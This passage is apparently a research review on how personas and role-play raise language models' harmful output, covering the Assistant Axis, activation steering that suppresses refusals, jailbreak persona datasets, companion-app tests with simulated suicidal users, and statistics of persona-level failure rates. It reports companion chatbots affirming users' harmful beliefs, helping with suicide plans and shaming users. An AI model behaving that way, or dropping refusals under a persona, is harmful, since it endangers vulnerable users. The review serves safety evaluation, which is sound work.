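The psychopathy persona raised Gemma-3-27B's harmful output rate by 43 percentage points, while high agreeableness lowered it by 4. Output rates don't explain this difference, so researchers look for a cause by recording a model's activations (the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text) while it plays different characters. This requires access to the model's weights, so the evidence comes from open-weight models.

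### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues compared 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under each of a role's five system prompts, for 1,200 responses per role. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

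A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model fully played the role, partly played it while still calling itself an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers discarded the responses that didn't play the role, then averaged the activations at the network's middle layer separately for full and partial performances. Each average is a role vector, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463 of them.

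The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining difference, and so on. On all three models, the first component ran from analysts, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way on every model, with correlations above 0.92. Later components matched less well across models, and Gemma's third had almost nothing in common with the others'.

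The researchers computed these components from the roles alone, then checked where the model's default character fell. On the first component, scaled so that the roles span 0 to 1, the default was within 0.03 of the end with the analysts. On the next nine components it was much closer to the middle. The characters therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the default assistant.

Lu and colleagues turned this into a direction that anyone can compute for another model:

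$$v=\bar h_{\text{default}}-\bar r.$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar r$ is the average of the fully played role vectors. This direction is the Assistant Axis. Projecting a response's activations onto it gives a number that is higher the closer the model is to its default character.

"Distance from the assistant" therefore means position along a single line, and two characters at the same distance can differ in every other respect. The line also leaves out most of the variation in activations, since all the components of the role map together account for only 19% to 34% of it on ordinary chat responses. The rest probably reflects the response's topic and sentence structure.

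The axis seems to exist before chatbot training. The pretrained version of Gemma has nearly the same first component as the finished chatbot (a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Some of that similarity may come from the text, because the researchers ran the pretrained model on responses that the chatbot had written. But when they pushed pretrained models toward the assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. So chatbot training may build the assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

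### Distance and harmful answers

To test whether distance from the assistant predicts harm, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten innocuous questions, producing 2,750 opening turns in which the model took on a role and answered one of the questions. They then paired every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, which gave 1.21 million responses per model. The 275 roles are by far the largest set of personas that anyone has tested with harmful requests.

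The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model, so distance explains about 15% to 27% of the variance in harmful output rates. The 2,750 openings aren't independent, since each role supplies ten of them. But even with a sample size of 275, one for each role, a correlation of 0.39 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.49, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

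The relationship between distance from the assistant and harm is also lopsided, because openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while openings far from it led to anything from few to many. The researchers give the example of the angel and the demon, which are about equally far from the assistant, though the demon produces more harmful answers. A straight-line correlation describes this pattern poorly. Harmful personas usually seem to be far from the assistant, but their distance doesn't seem to be a good measure of how harmful they are.

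Chance probably accounts for little of the remaining 73% to 85% of the variance, because 440 questions are enough to measure each rate to within two or three points. Most of that variance must come from differences between roles that the axis doesn't capture. The individual results appear only as a scatter plot for Qwen, so it isn't possible to calculate what share of the excess came from the worst few roles.

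The same researchers also tested personas that someone had designed to comply. These came from an existing jailbreak dataset that pairs each harmful request with a character likely to go along with it. The harmful output rate was between 65.3% and 88.5% on the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of questions without a persona. (The judge model agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200 responses.)

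Those rates are at least 14 times the baseline and well above the 53.3% for the worst prompted persona in *Persona Non Grata*. The comparison is a little unfair because each jailbreak persona was tested only on requests that suited it, while an ordinary sweep tests every persona on every request. The average is 88.5%, so nearly all of these personas must be harmful, and a few of them can't account for most of the excess.

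### Holding the model near the assistant

The correlation alone doesn't show that distance causes harm. Roles far from the assistant tend to be theatrical, for instance, and the theatrical writing might be the cause instead. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the distance directly while leaving the persona's prompt in place.

Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis:

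$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is now the axis scaled to a length of one, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the projection and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed projection. If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 7, the min term in the formula is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 2, the formula adds three units of $v$, which raises the projection to 5. Capping therefore changes the activation only when the model has drifted too far from the assistant.

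Capping reduced harmful responses to the jailbreak personas by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama. It hardly changed scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many settings and chose the one with the best results, so the reduction could be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

This is good evidence that distance from the assistant causes part of the harm. But cutting a harmful response rate of at least 65.3% by 60% still leaves more than a quarter of responses harmful, far above the rate without a persona. Something else about these personas therefore also causes harm, even when the model stays close to the assistant.

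When the researchers pushed activations steadily toward the assistant, the models usually gave harmless advice rather than refusing. For example, when asked how to disrupt a business, Llama suggested a boycott where it had previously suggested vandalism. Pushing the other way raised the harmful output rate only slightly, perhaps because the jailbreaks already succeeded so often.

A separate team, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), repeated the steering result on Qwen in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They used one jailbreak persona with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering toward the assistant cut the average rate of useful harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away raised it only to 57.7%.

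However, the axis itself changes with the language. When Yoo and colleagues rebuilt it in 31 languages, its cosine similarity to the English version ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two separate English versions had a similarity of 0.97. In languages with less text on the web, the default assistant was closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. English was the only language in which the default stayed above the minimum that Lu and colleagues set. A cap tuned in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in the other 30 languages, even with no persona.

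If a model starts closer to role-play in Swahili, a persona may need to move it less before it gives harmful answers, and tests in English would understate the effect. This is still a conjecture, and the measured benefit of using a language's own axis was small, about two percentage points when steering away from the assistant.

### An evil character that still refuses

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemma-3-27B an openly evil persona, a character who enjoys cruelty and wants to help people do damage. By default, the model complied with none of the harmful requests. If a character's values decide how a model behaves when its persona is far from the assistant, this persona should have been among the most harmful.

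Yet the psychopathy persona in *Persona Non Grata* had a harmful output rate of 53.3% on the same model. The two studies used different requests and judged the answers differently, which could explain some of the gap. The openly malicious description may also have caused refusals that a list of personality adjectives would not have, just as a malicious description caused refusals on GPT-4o mini. In one example, Gemma refused to play the evil character even though the user had only asked what makes a meaningful life.

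The refusals hid a change in the network. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and used its choices to estimate how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained a linear predictor to read these preferences from the model's activations, using only the default assistant's choices. The evil persona's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). But when the researchers applied the predictor to the evil persona's activations, its predictions correlated weakly with that persona's own preferences (0.24).

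The researchers also compared harmful tasks with harmless versions on the same topic, supplying the answers so that refusals wouldn't affect the comparison. The predictor scored the harmless tasks higher under the default assistant and the harmful ones higher under the evil persona. A similar predictor that used the text of the conversation instead of Gemma's activations did not show this reversal. So part of the network seems to represent what the model's current character favors, whichever character that is.

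The evil persona and the default assistant both refused harmful requests at first, but pushing the activations along this preference direction revealed a difference that the refusals had hidden. Compliance rose from 0% to 95% with the evil persona, while the same push raised it to 45% with the default assistant.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue more broadly from results like these in *Where is the Mind?* that a model may have no fixed judgments of its own for a persona to filter, because its representations of what is good or true depend on the persona. Both also worked on the preference study, so their argument is an interpretation of the evidence rather than independent support.

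*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support. It examines a model fine-tuned to take on an evil character when a trigger appears in the prompt. The model's answers showed the character more strongly when its activation along an "evil" direction was stronger. Jailbreaks that suited the character activated this direction, while plain malicious requests hardly did.

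The preference results may not hold for every model or every way of creating a character. On the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the predictor read preferences well, but pushing along its direction barely changed the model's choices. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned that model to be a sadist, a predictor trained on the default assistant told them almost nothing about the sadist's preferences. Fine-tuned versions of Freddy Krueger or Gaston may therefore be harmful for different internal reasons than prompted villains are. (A predictor did carry over to eleven characters fine-tuned into Llama-3.1-8B, so fine-tuning alone doesn't settle it.)

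### How a persona can block a refusal

The evil persona shows refusal winning over the character. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the opposite case, in which the character wins. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found a direction for a compliant character, one that answers everything directly. They then measured responses to 313 harmful requests with and without it:

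| Model and condition | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama, compliant direction added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Llama, added and later removed | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen, unchanged | 69.0% | 5.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen, compliant direction added | 31.9% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen, added and later removed | 75.7% | 12.8% | 11.5% |

A network processes text in layers, and "later removed" means that the researchers took the compliant direction back out at a later layer. This restored most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The models must therefore still have contained the information needed to refuse. Zhong and Li conclude that the network still determines that it should refuse, but the compliant persona stops it from expressing the refusal.

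Their headline figure for Llama is higher, at 96.8% of requests refused, but they got it by removing the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the intervention. The 85.9% in the table is therefore better evidence.

Adding the compliant direction almost eliminated Llama's refusals, but more than half of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful. These were typically incoherent or off topic. The 42.2% rate of harmful responses is uncertain because it rests almost entirely on Llama Guard's classifications. The other automated judge gave the responses an average harm score of only 0.07 out of 1.

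The compliant and refusal directions are both nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis. The compliant direction's cosine similarity with the axis is 0.10 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. A character can therefore become more compliant without moving away from the assistant. This is consistent with the 275-role sweep, in which roles near the assistant were almost never harmful, because the sweep used roles such as reviewer and consultant and didn't include an assistant whose main trait is never refusing.

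### Distance plus values

These results suggest that moving away from the assistant weakens the habits that keep a model harmless, and that the character's own values then determine how the model behaves. The angel and the demon, for example, are equally far from the assistant but have different values. Lu and colleagues interpret their sweep in much the same way. The 2023 ChatGPT test also fits this explanation, since toxicity there correlated at 0.7 with how "bad" a model rated each persona.

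The account also explains why the excess could be concentrated in a few roles when the panel is varied. If a third of the roles are far from the assistant, a third have harmful values, and the two traits are unrelated, only one role in nine has both. A panel with many dark or reckless characters would spread the excess across more roles, as in *Persona Non Grata*.

Distance from the assistant may even explain the oddest result in *Persona Non Grata*, that a careless and disorganized persona was the most harmful on Llama. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 personality traits instead of roles, the first component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. "Disorganized" was among the traits least like Gemma's assistant, and "impulsive" was among those least like Qwen's. A careless character may therefore be far from the assistant even if it has no wish to do harm. This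 explanation is a guess, because nobody has measured where the personas from *Persona Non Grata* fall on the axis.

The axis also helps explain why personas fade in long conversations. A model's position on it depended mostly on the user's latest message. In one conversation that began with a jailbreak persona, questions about the character's background moved Qwen further from the assistant, and requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, it refused the next harmful question half the time. This may be why the characters in *Persistent Personas?* faded faster when users asked for everyday help.

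Several other results don't fit this account well. An openly evil character should be far from the assistant and have harmful values, yet Gemma complied with none of the requests when playing one. The account also needs to include whether the persona triggers a refusal or blocks one. The steering reversal on Llama-3.1-8B is even harder to explain, because conscientiousness is one of the most assistant-like traits, but Li and colleagues found that it points away from refusal more than any other trait they tested.

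The account also doesn't explain why the same persona does more harm on one model family than on another. The refusal mechanism may differ between families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped internal signals between matched pairs of requests to find out what information refusals depend on. Refusals depended mainly on a narrow signal that the request is harmful in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and on moral content more broadly in Llama-3.1-8B. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. If a persona changes how a model weighs right and wrong, it might weaken refusals more on Llama than on OLMo. Reblitz-Richardson didn't test personas, and the samples were small, with 42 pairs for OLMo and 19 for Qwen.

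It is also unclear how much of the variance a role's values explain. The 275-role sweep measured distance but did not score each role's values. Rating the roles from angel to demon and adding that score to the analysis would show how much of the remaining 73% to 85% values explain. The three models in the sweep are from 2024 and 2025 and did not reason before answering, so the axis may look different in the models most people now use.

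## Tests of companion apps in use

On a companion app, the character is only one of the things that shape an answer. The company chooses a model, often fine-tunes it to stay in character and talk more freely, and adds its own instructions and filters. On many apps, users write the characters. Outside researchers see only the finished product, and they usually can't run it without a character to measure a baseline rate of harmful output.

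Some studies of these apps compare characters, and others compare the simulated users who talk to them.

### Two hundred characters on each of 16 platforms

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) came closest to a laboratory sweep in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*. On each of 16 platforms, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, they tested the 100 most popular characters and 100 others picked at random from the default listing. They divided 5,000 harmful questions among the characters in each set, so every character answered 50. A judge model then rated the answers as safe or unsafe.

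On average, 65.1% of the characters' answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The platforms ranged from just under 39% to 80%, and every general-purpose model was below 25%. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers asked each question twice in a row and judged both answers together. If the two answers were independent, a 41% chance of an unsafe answer each time would produce a rate of 65%. The general-purpose models were tested the same way, according to the paper, so the gap between the two groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

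Fifty questions give only a rough score for one character. Two characters with the same true rate of 65% would score ten or more points apart about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of scores on each platform with the distribution expected by chance if all its characters were identical. The two distributions differed significantly on all 16 platforms, so true rates do vary among characters on the same platform.

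The researchers also had a language model label each character's occupation, personality and relationship to the user. These are some of the average differences from the character's own platform:

| Type of character | Difference from platform average |
|---|---|
| Villain, criminal, sex worker or adult content creator | more than +15 points |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +13 points |
| Enemy of the user | +8 points |
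| Friend of the user | −4 points |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −10 points |

Characters rank in much the same order as in laboratory sweeps, but the platform affects the rate of unsafe answers more than the character does. On an average platform, a humble character would give unsafe answers about 55% of the time, three times the rate of the general-purpose models, and a villain about 80%. The average character's rate is 47 percentage points above the general-purpose average, and the villain's is 62 points above it. If villains made up a tenth of the characters, they would account for only about 13% of the total excess over that average.

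That estimate treats all villains as average, though some are surely much worse. It also attributes the whole gap to the characters, although much of it may come from the platforms' models and instructions. The labels don't isolate causes either. For example, some platforms run certain characters in an adult mode, which may explain part of the high score for sex workers.

### Three characters and a user in crisis

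Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organization FAR.AI released *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* in October 2026. They tested Replika, four general-purpose chatbots and three Character.AI characters (Bully Cheerleader, Best Friend and Therapist). The three characters ran on the same default model.

Six simulated users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, talked to each chatbot. Each user was simulated at two stages, with suicidal thoughts but no plan in half of the conversations and with a plan in the other half. The researchers kept ten 20-turn conversations for each combination of chatbot, user and stage, or 960 in total.

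A judge model flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as shaming the user, playing down the danger or endorsing the plan. The study calls five or more flags in one conversation "high-intensity harm." One reply can receive several flags, so two bad replies may be enough. The table gives the share of conversations that reached the threshold, with 95% intervals calculated as if the 120 conversations per chatbot were independent.

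| Chatbot | High-intensity harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% | 86–96% |
| Character.AI, Bully | 86.7% | 79–92% |
| Character.AI, Friend | 85.0% | 78–90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 75–88% |
| Replika | 76.7% | 68–83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 28–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 11–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 6–17% |

The three Character.AI characters are too close together to rank, and the Bully isn't clearly worse than the Friend. The general-purpose models differ from one another far more. Grok, with no companion character, did about as badly as the companion apps.

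For individual simulated users, the companion rates run from 30% to 100% when the user has suicidal thoughts and from 70% to 100% when the user has a plan. Each rate comes from only ten conversations, so three out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, seven out of ten with 35% to 93%, and ten out of ten with 69% or more. With 24 rates at each stage, some will be low by luck. If all 24 true rates were 85%, the lowest measured rate would be 60% or less about 70% of the time.

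The threshold also hides differences between characters. Suppose each of a chatbot's 20 replies has the same independent chance of receiving one flag. If that chance is 15%, 17% of conversations would reach five flags. At 35%, 88% would, and at 50%, 99% would. Characters at 35% and 50% would therefore look almost equally harmful. The companion apps averaged between 12 and 17 flags per conversation, far above the threshold.

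The kinds of flags show that the characters do behave differently:

| Average flags per conversation | Bully | Friend | Therapist | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming, user has thoughts | 4.60 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Shaming, user has a plan | 1.22 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Affirming harmful beliefs, user has a plan | 2.17 | 4.28 | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Helping the plan along, user has a plan | 0.95 | 2.13 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
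| Giving information on methods, user has a plan | 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The Bully humiliates users, while the Friend agrees with them. Once the user had a plan, the Friend drew about twice as many flags per conversation as the Bully for affirming a harmful belief or helping with the plan. Counting flags gives an insult the same weight as practical help with suicide. Under any sensible weighting, the Friend would be worse than the Bully at this stage.

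A character's label can also mislead. The Therapist scoffed at a middle-aged man who said he felt like a burden. When the simulated widow said she was about to carry out her plan, Replika stayed warm and replied as if she were going to bed.

The number of flags varied more with the simulated user than with the character. When users had a plan, the average ranged from 17.9 flags for the Therapist to 21.2 for the Friend. Across simulated users, the average over the four companion configurations ranged from 8.9 for a 26-year-old woman to 29.2 for the widow.

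The paper calls companion harm "crisis-agnostic," which is hard to reconcile with its results. Replika's flags tripled from 6.0 to 18.0 per conversation when the user had a suicide plan. The researchers acknowledge that some of that increase may come from the judge, which may react more strongly to explicit talk of suicide.

Six experts reviewed the definitions of the flags, but their review doesn't show that the judge applied them correctly. Only four of the six accepted the original definition of "substituting professional care," which the researchers then revised. That flag makes up about 30% of the companion apps' total when users have a plan. Errors in defining or applying the flags could change the exact rates, but they probably can't explain the difference between 10% for Claude and 85% or more for the Character.AI characters.

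### Neutral characters and vulnerable users

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (May 2026), Juneja and Lomidze held the characters nearly fixed and varied the users. Nine simulated users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Each user first spent 40 exchanges getting to know the chatbot, then worked through scenarios such as asking for support with skipping meals. There were 25 scenarios in all.

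A judge model classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful, and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586. (The paper's breakdown of Replika's replies by type of user adds up to 14.2%.) These are shares of replies, so they aren't comparable with the shares of conversations in the crisis study.

The 35.7% figure for Character.AI comes from only two characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend." Juneja and Lomidze avoided openly toxic characters, such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully," because they could inflate the harm rate. That makes sense for a comparison with Replika, but it excludes the likely worst cases. The study can't show how much characters on Character.AI differ, and its figure isn't an estimate for the whole platform.

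Replika's rate of harmful replies differed greatly between simulated users. It was 26.6% with the users who had eating disorders and 7.3% with the anxious ones. The two users with eating disorders received 22% of the replies but about 42% of the harmful ones. By scenario, the rate ranged from zero to 62.5%. But most of the rates for a particular condition within a scenario are based on about 32 replies to two users, and replies within a conversation aren't independent.

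Nearly all the harmful replies agreed with the user. About 91% of Replika's replies supported the user or echoed what they had said. This is harmless when the user is talking about a hobby, but when a user stated an intention to do something dangerous, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. In one example, Replika praised a user's self-awareness and promised to support a plan to eat nothing the next day. Replies that changed the subject or set a boundary were rare and almost never harmful.

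The two studies seem to disagree about how Replika responds to suicidal users. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies in their scenario about active suicidal thoughts and 6.2% in the one about passive thoughts, while the crisis study flagged Replika about six times per conversation even when the user had no plan. Different definitions of harm probably explain much of the disagreement. About four-fifths of the crisis study's flags were for playing down the danger, replacing human contact or substituting for professional care. A judge asked only whether a reply is harmful could easily rate many such replies as harmless.

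Juneja and Lomidze's judge also needs a stricter check. It matched human safety labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If harmful replies were as rare in that sample as in the full Replika data, a judge that labeled every reply harmless would have scored about 85%.

*CompanionSafe* uses 1,300 settings and ten models playing companions, but it reports its main results by model, type of harm and conversation length, not by character. It also generates each character to suit one simulated user, which makes it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the character or the user. It tests models directly, not deployed apps.

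Its results do show why single-question tests can miss failures. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations were unsafe, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. Only 16% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations became unsafe in the first reply. A constant chance of about 4.6% per reply would also make 28% of seven-turn conversations unsafe, so these figures don't show that later replies are riskier.

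### Harm by agreement and harm by villainy

In *Persona Non Grata*, the highly agreeable persona was the safest prompted persona on Llama and Gemma. On Character.AI, the agreeable Friend did at least as much harm as the Bully. Both results can be right because the tests measure different failures. Kindness gives a character a reason to refuse a harmful request, such as one for malware, but it may also lead the character to agree with a desperate user.

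A ranking of personas based on tests with harmful requests may therefore be a poor predictor of which personas cause more harm in companion apps, and the order might even be reversed. The evidence for a full reversal is weak, since it rests on one Friend and one Bully with similar flag totals. The evidence that the two cause different kinds of harm is much stronger.

High platform-wide rates are also consistent with the large differences in laboratory sweeps. If the average character already fails most of the time, the worst one can't fail much more often, and a threshold of five flags narrows the differences further.

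Still, the harm in the crisis study is unlikely to come mainly from a few bad characters. If people used its three Character.AI characters equally, 88.1% of conversations would reach the threshold, and removing the Bully would raise that to 88.8%. A platform could reduce the villains' harm by blocking or labelling them, but reducing the harm from agreeing with users would require changing the model or product behind every character. Grok's results suggest that a model can have this problem without an assigned persona, and models can also drift from their default character in emotional conversations.

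### Which characters people talk to

Public traffic data exists for at least one companion app, Character.AI. For *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph (2025) collected the pages of about three million characters, with their chat counts, between July 2024 and January 2025. Roughly 48,000 characters, or 1.6%, accounted for more than 80% of the chats, while the median character had 373 chats.

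The most popular was Scaramouche, a video game villain, with 457 million. "Alice the Bully," an openly hostile character that Juneja and Lomidze avoided, ranked fourth with 259 million. "Psychologist," which invites people to discuss their mental health, was also in the top ten, with 197 million.

These shares are approximate. Lee and Joseph started from creators featured on the homepage and followed their links to other users, which may have favored popular characters. They recorded at most five characters per creator and couldn't see private ones. The traffic has probably changed since then, because Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025 and more than half of its users had been 24 or younger.

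Wei and colleagues tested what the characters say, which Lee and Joseph did not, and found that the popular characters were less safe than the random ones on 13 of 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight and reached about ten points on some of them. Their published dataset includes the characters' answers and each character's popularity, so researchers could estimate how much of the harm users see comes from the most popular characters. That estimate would be uncertain if a few characters receive most of the traffic, because each character was asked only 50 questions.

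## What uneven persona effects do to an averaged failure rate

An average harmful output rate can weight each persona by its share of the traffic. Most persona studies report a simpler average that counts every persona equally, such as the average refusal rate of 95 fine-tuned personas. Either kind can hide large differences between personas. It can also be far off when only a few personas are tested, even if each one answers thousands of requests.

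If persona $i$ has the true rate $p_i$ and receives a share $w_i$ of all requests, the average is

$$\mu=\sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

Suppose a platform has 1,000 equally popular personas. Of these, 990 fail on (give a harmful response to) 0.1% of harmful requests, and the other ten fail on 30%. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.40%, but no persona has a rate close to that. The ten harmful personas account for 0.30 of the 0.40 percentage points, or about 75% of the failures.

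Suppose the ten characters become more popular and their share of use rises from 1% to 3%. The average failure rate becomes 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 30%, or about 1.0%. This is about two and a half times the earlier average, although neither the model nor the characters have changed. A company that watched only the average might mistakenly look for a fault in its latest update.

The average is also a poor guide to how many personas ever fail. If each persona answers 100 requests, the platform should expect about 400 failures in total. If all 1,000 personas had the average rate, 33% of them would fail at least once. In the uneven population only about 10% would, because the ten harmful personas would fail about 30 times each and most of the others would never fail. Counting the personas with at least one failure is therefore a simple way to check for uneven rates. If 400 failures come from 330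 personas, the rates may well be similar, but if they come from 100 personas, the rates must differ a lot.

### Why more responses can't make up for a small panel

Researchers rarely test every persona. Suppose they draw $J$ personas at random from the platform and collect $m$ responses from each. A persona's measured rate is its true rate plus a chance error with variance $p(1-p)/m$. The true rates also vary from persona to persona, with variance $\sigma^2$. The two variances add because the chance error is zero on average for every persona, and averaging over $J$ personas divides both by $J$:

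$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}+\frac{s^2}{Jm}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the panel's average and $s^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over personas. Collecting more responses per persona reduces only the sampling noise, $s^2/(Jm)$. The between-persona part of the variance, $\sigma^2/J$, does not depend on $m$.

On the invented platform, $\sigma$ is about 3 percentage points. With 25 personas, variation between personas alone gives a standard error of 0.6 points, larger than the 0.40% average. Increasing the responses per persona from 100 to 10,000 would lower the total standard error by less than 2%.

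Survey statisticians express the same problem as a design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula, written here as $1+\rho(m-1)$, where $m$ is the number of responses per persona and the correlation $\rho$ measures how alike two responses from the same persona are. On the invented platform $\rho$ is about 0.22, so with 100 responses per persona the design effect is 23. The 2,500 responses from 25 personas therefore estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 108 independent responses would.

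Even the standard error makes the panel look better than it is, because the possible results aren't spread evenly around the truth:

| Harmful personas in a random panel of 25 | Chance | Average the study would find |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0.1% |
| One | 20% | 1.3% |
| Two or more | 2% | 2.5% or more |

The study would never find an average near 0.40%. It would usually find 0.1%, a quarter of the true figure, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the data. If each of the 25 personas answered 1,000 requests, the 95% interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.14%. Adjusting for differences between personas wouldn't help, because researchers can estimate those differences only from their panel, and a panel with none of the ten harmful personas would show almost no variation.

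More personas do help. A random panel needs about 260 of the 1,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. With a fixed budget, it is better to test many personas briefly than a few thoroughly. If the researchers can afford 10,000 responses, 25 personas with 400 requests each give a standard error of about 0.6 points. All 1,000 personas with ten requests each give about 0.06 points. (Each persona should get its own random ten requests, because otherwise the average would depend on how hard one particular set of ten was.)

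The brief test would also find most of the harmful personas. A persona that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten requests, compared with 1% for an ordinary one. The test would flag about 20 personas, half of them false alarms, and a second round of testing could separate the harmful ones from the rest. These figures assume that the judge makes no errors. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, the test would flag about 190 ordinary personas, and the second round would be much larger.

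### Two intervals for the same Llama average

Li and colleagues report an average harmful output rate of 17.3% for prompted personas on Llama-3.1-8B, with a 95% interval from 16% to 18%. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many random resamples of the 576 results. There is one result for each combination of 24 personas, eight domains and three runs.

The interval is so narrow that the bootstrap must have treated the 576 results as roughly independent. But each persona contributes 24 of them, and the three runs are nearly identical because the temperature was 0. In the paper's breakdown, the variance between personas is 0.0144 and the variance between runs is 0.00018, about 80 times smaller.

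Treating the personas as the sample gives a different interval. Across the 24 published rates, the standard deviation is 11.9 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of 24 gives a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from about 12% to 22%, five times as wide as the published one. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Average | Published interval | Personas treated as a sample |
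|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 16–18% | 12–22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 30–33% | 25–38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 24–27% | 20–31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 27–31% | 22–36% |

The right interval depends on the question. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for the similarity of results within a group. Clustered errors are correct when the population of interest contains groups beyond those in the sample. Here, each persona is a group. A question about what other personas of this kind would do on Llama covers many more than the 24 tested, so the right interval is 12% to 22%.

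The narrow interval suits a reader who cares only about these 24 personas, such as a company that offers exactly this set. Even for that reader, it is probably too wide, at least if the requests are also fixed, because repeating the test would hardly change the average.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction for test questions. It uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's performance on one fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. In a persona study, both the personas and the requests are samples from larger populations, so both add this kind of uncertainty. The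 wider intervals in the table allow for new personas but not for new requests.

The confidence intervals may still be too narrow. The calculation assumes that the personas are independent random draws, but Li and colleagues designed the panel by hand and included several near-duplicates. The usual formulas for clustered standard errors also underestimate them when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50. Averaging each persona's results first and using the wider multiplier for small samples, as in the table, avoids most of that underestimation when the rates are spread fairly evenly. It wouldn't correct for a panel that had missed a rare and very harmful kind of persona.

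Models can still be compared when their intervals are wide, because every model played the same personas. The wider intervals for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B overlap, but subtracting their rates persona by persona gives an average difference of 6.4 points, with an interval from about 2 to 11. Gemma is therefore probably more harmful than Qwen on personas like these.

Clustering also matters in ordinary benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones on two popular tests with groups of related questions.

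### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A platform with millions of characters can't test them all, even briefly, but it might test a sample and extrapolate to the worst cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops a way to do this for queries.

They start from each query's elicitation probability (its chance of drawing a harmful answer in one try), which gives the forecaster something to extrapolate even when the test produces no failures at all. The researchers convert each probability $p$ to a score,

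$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

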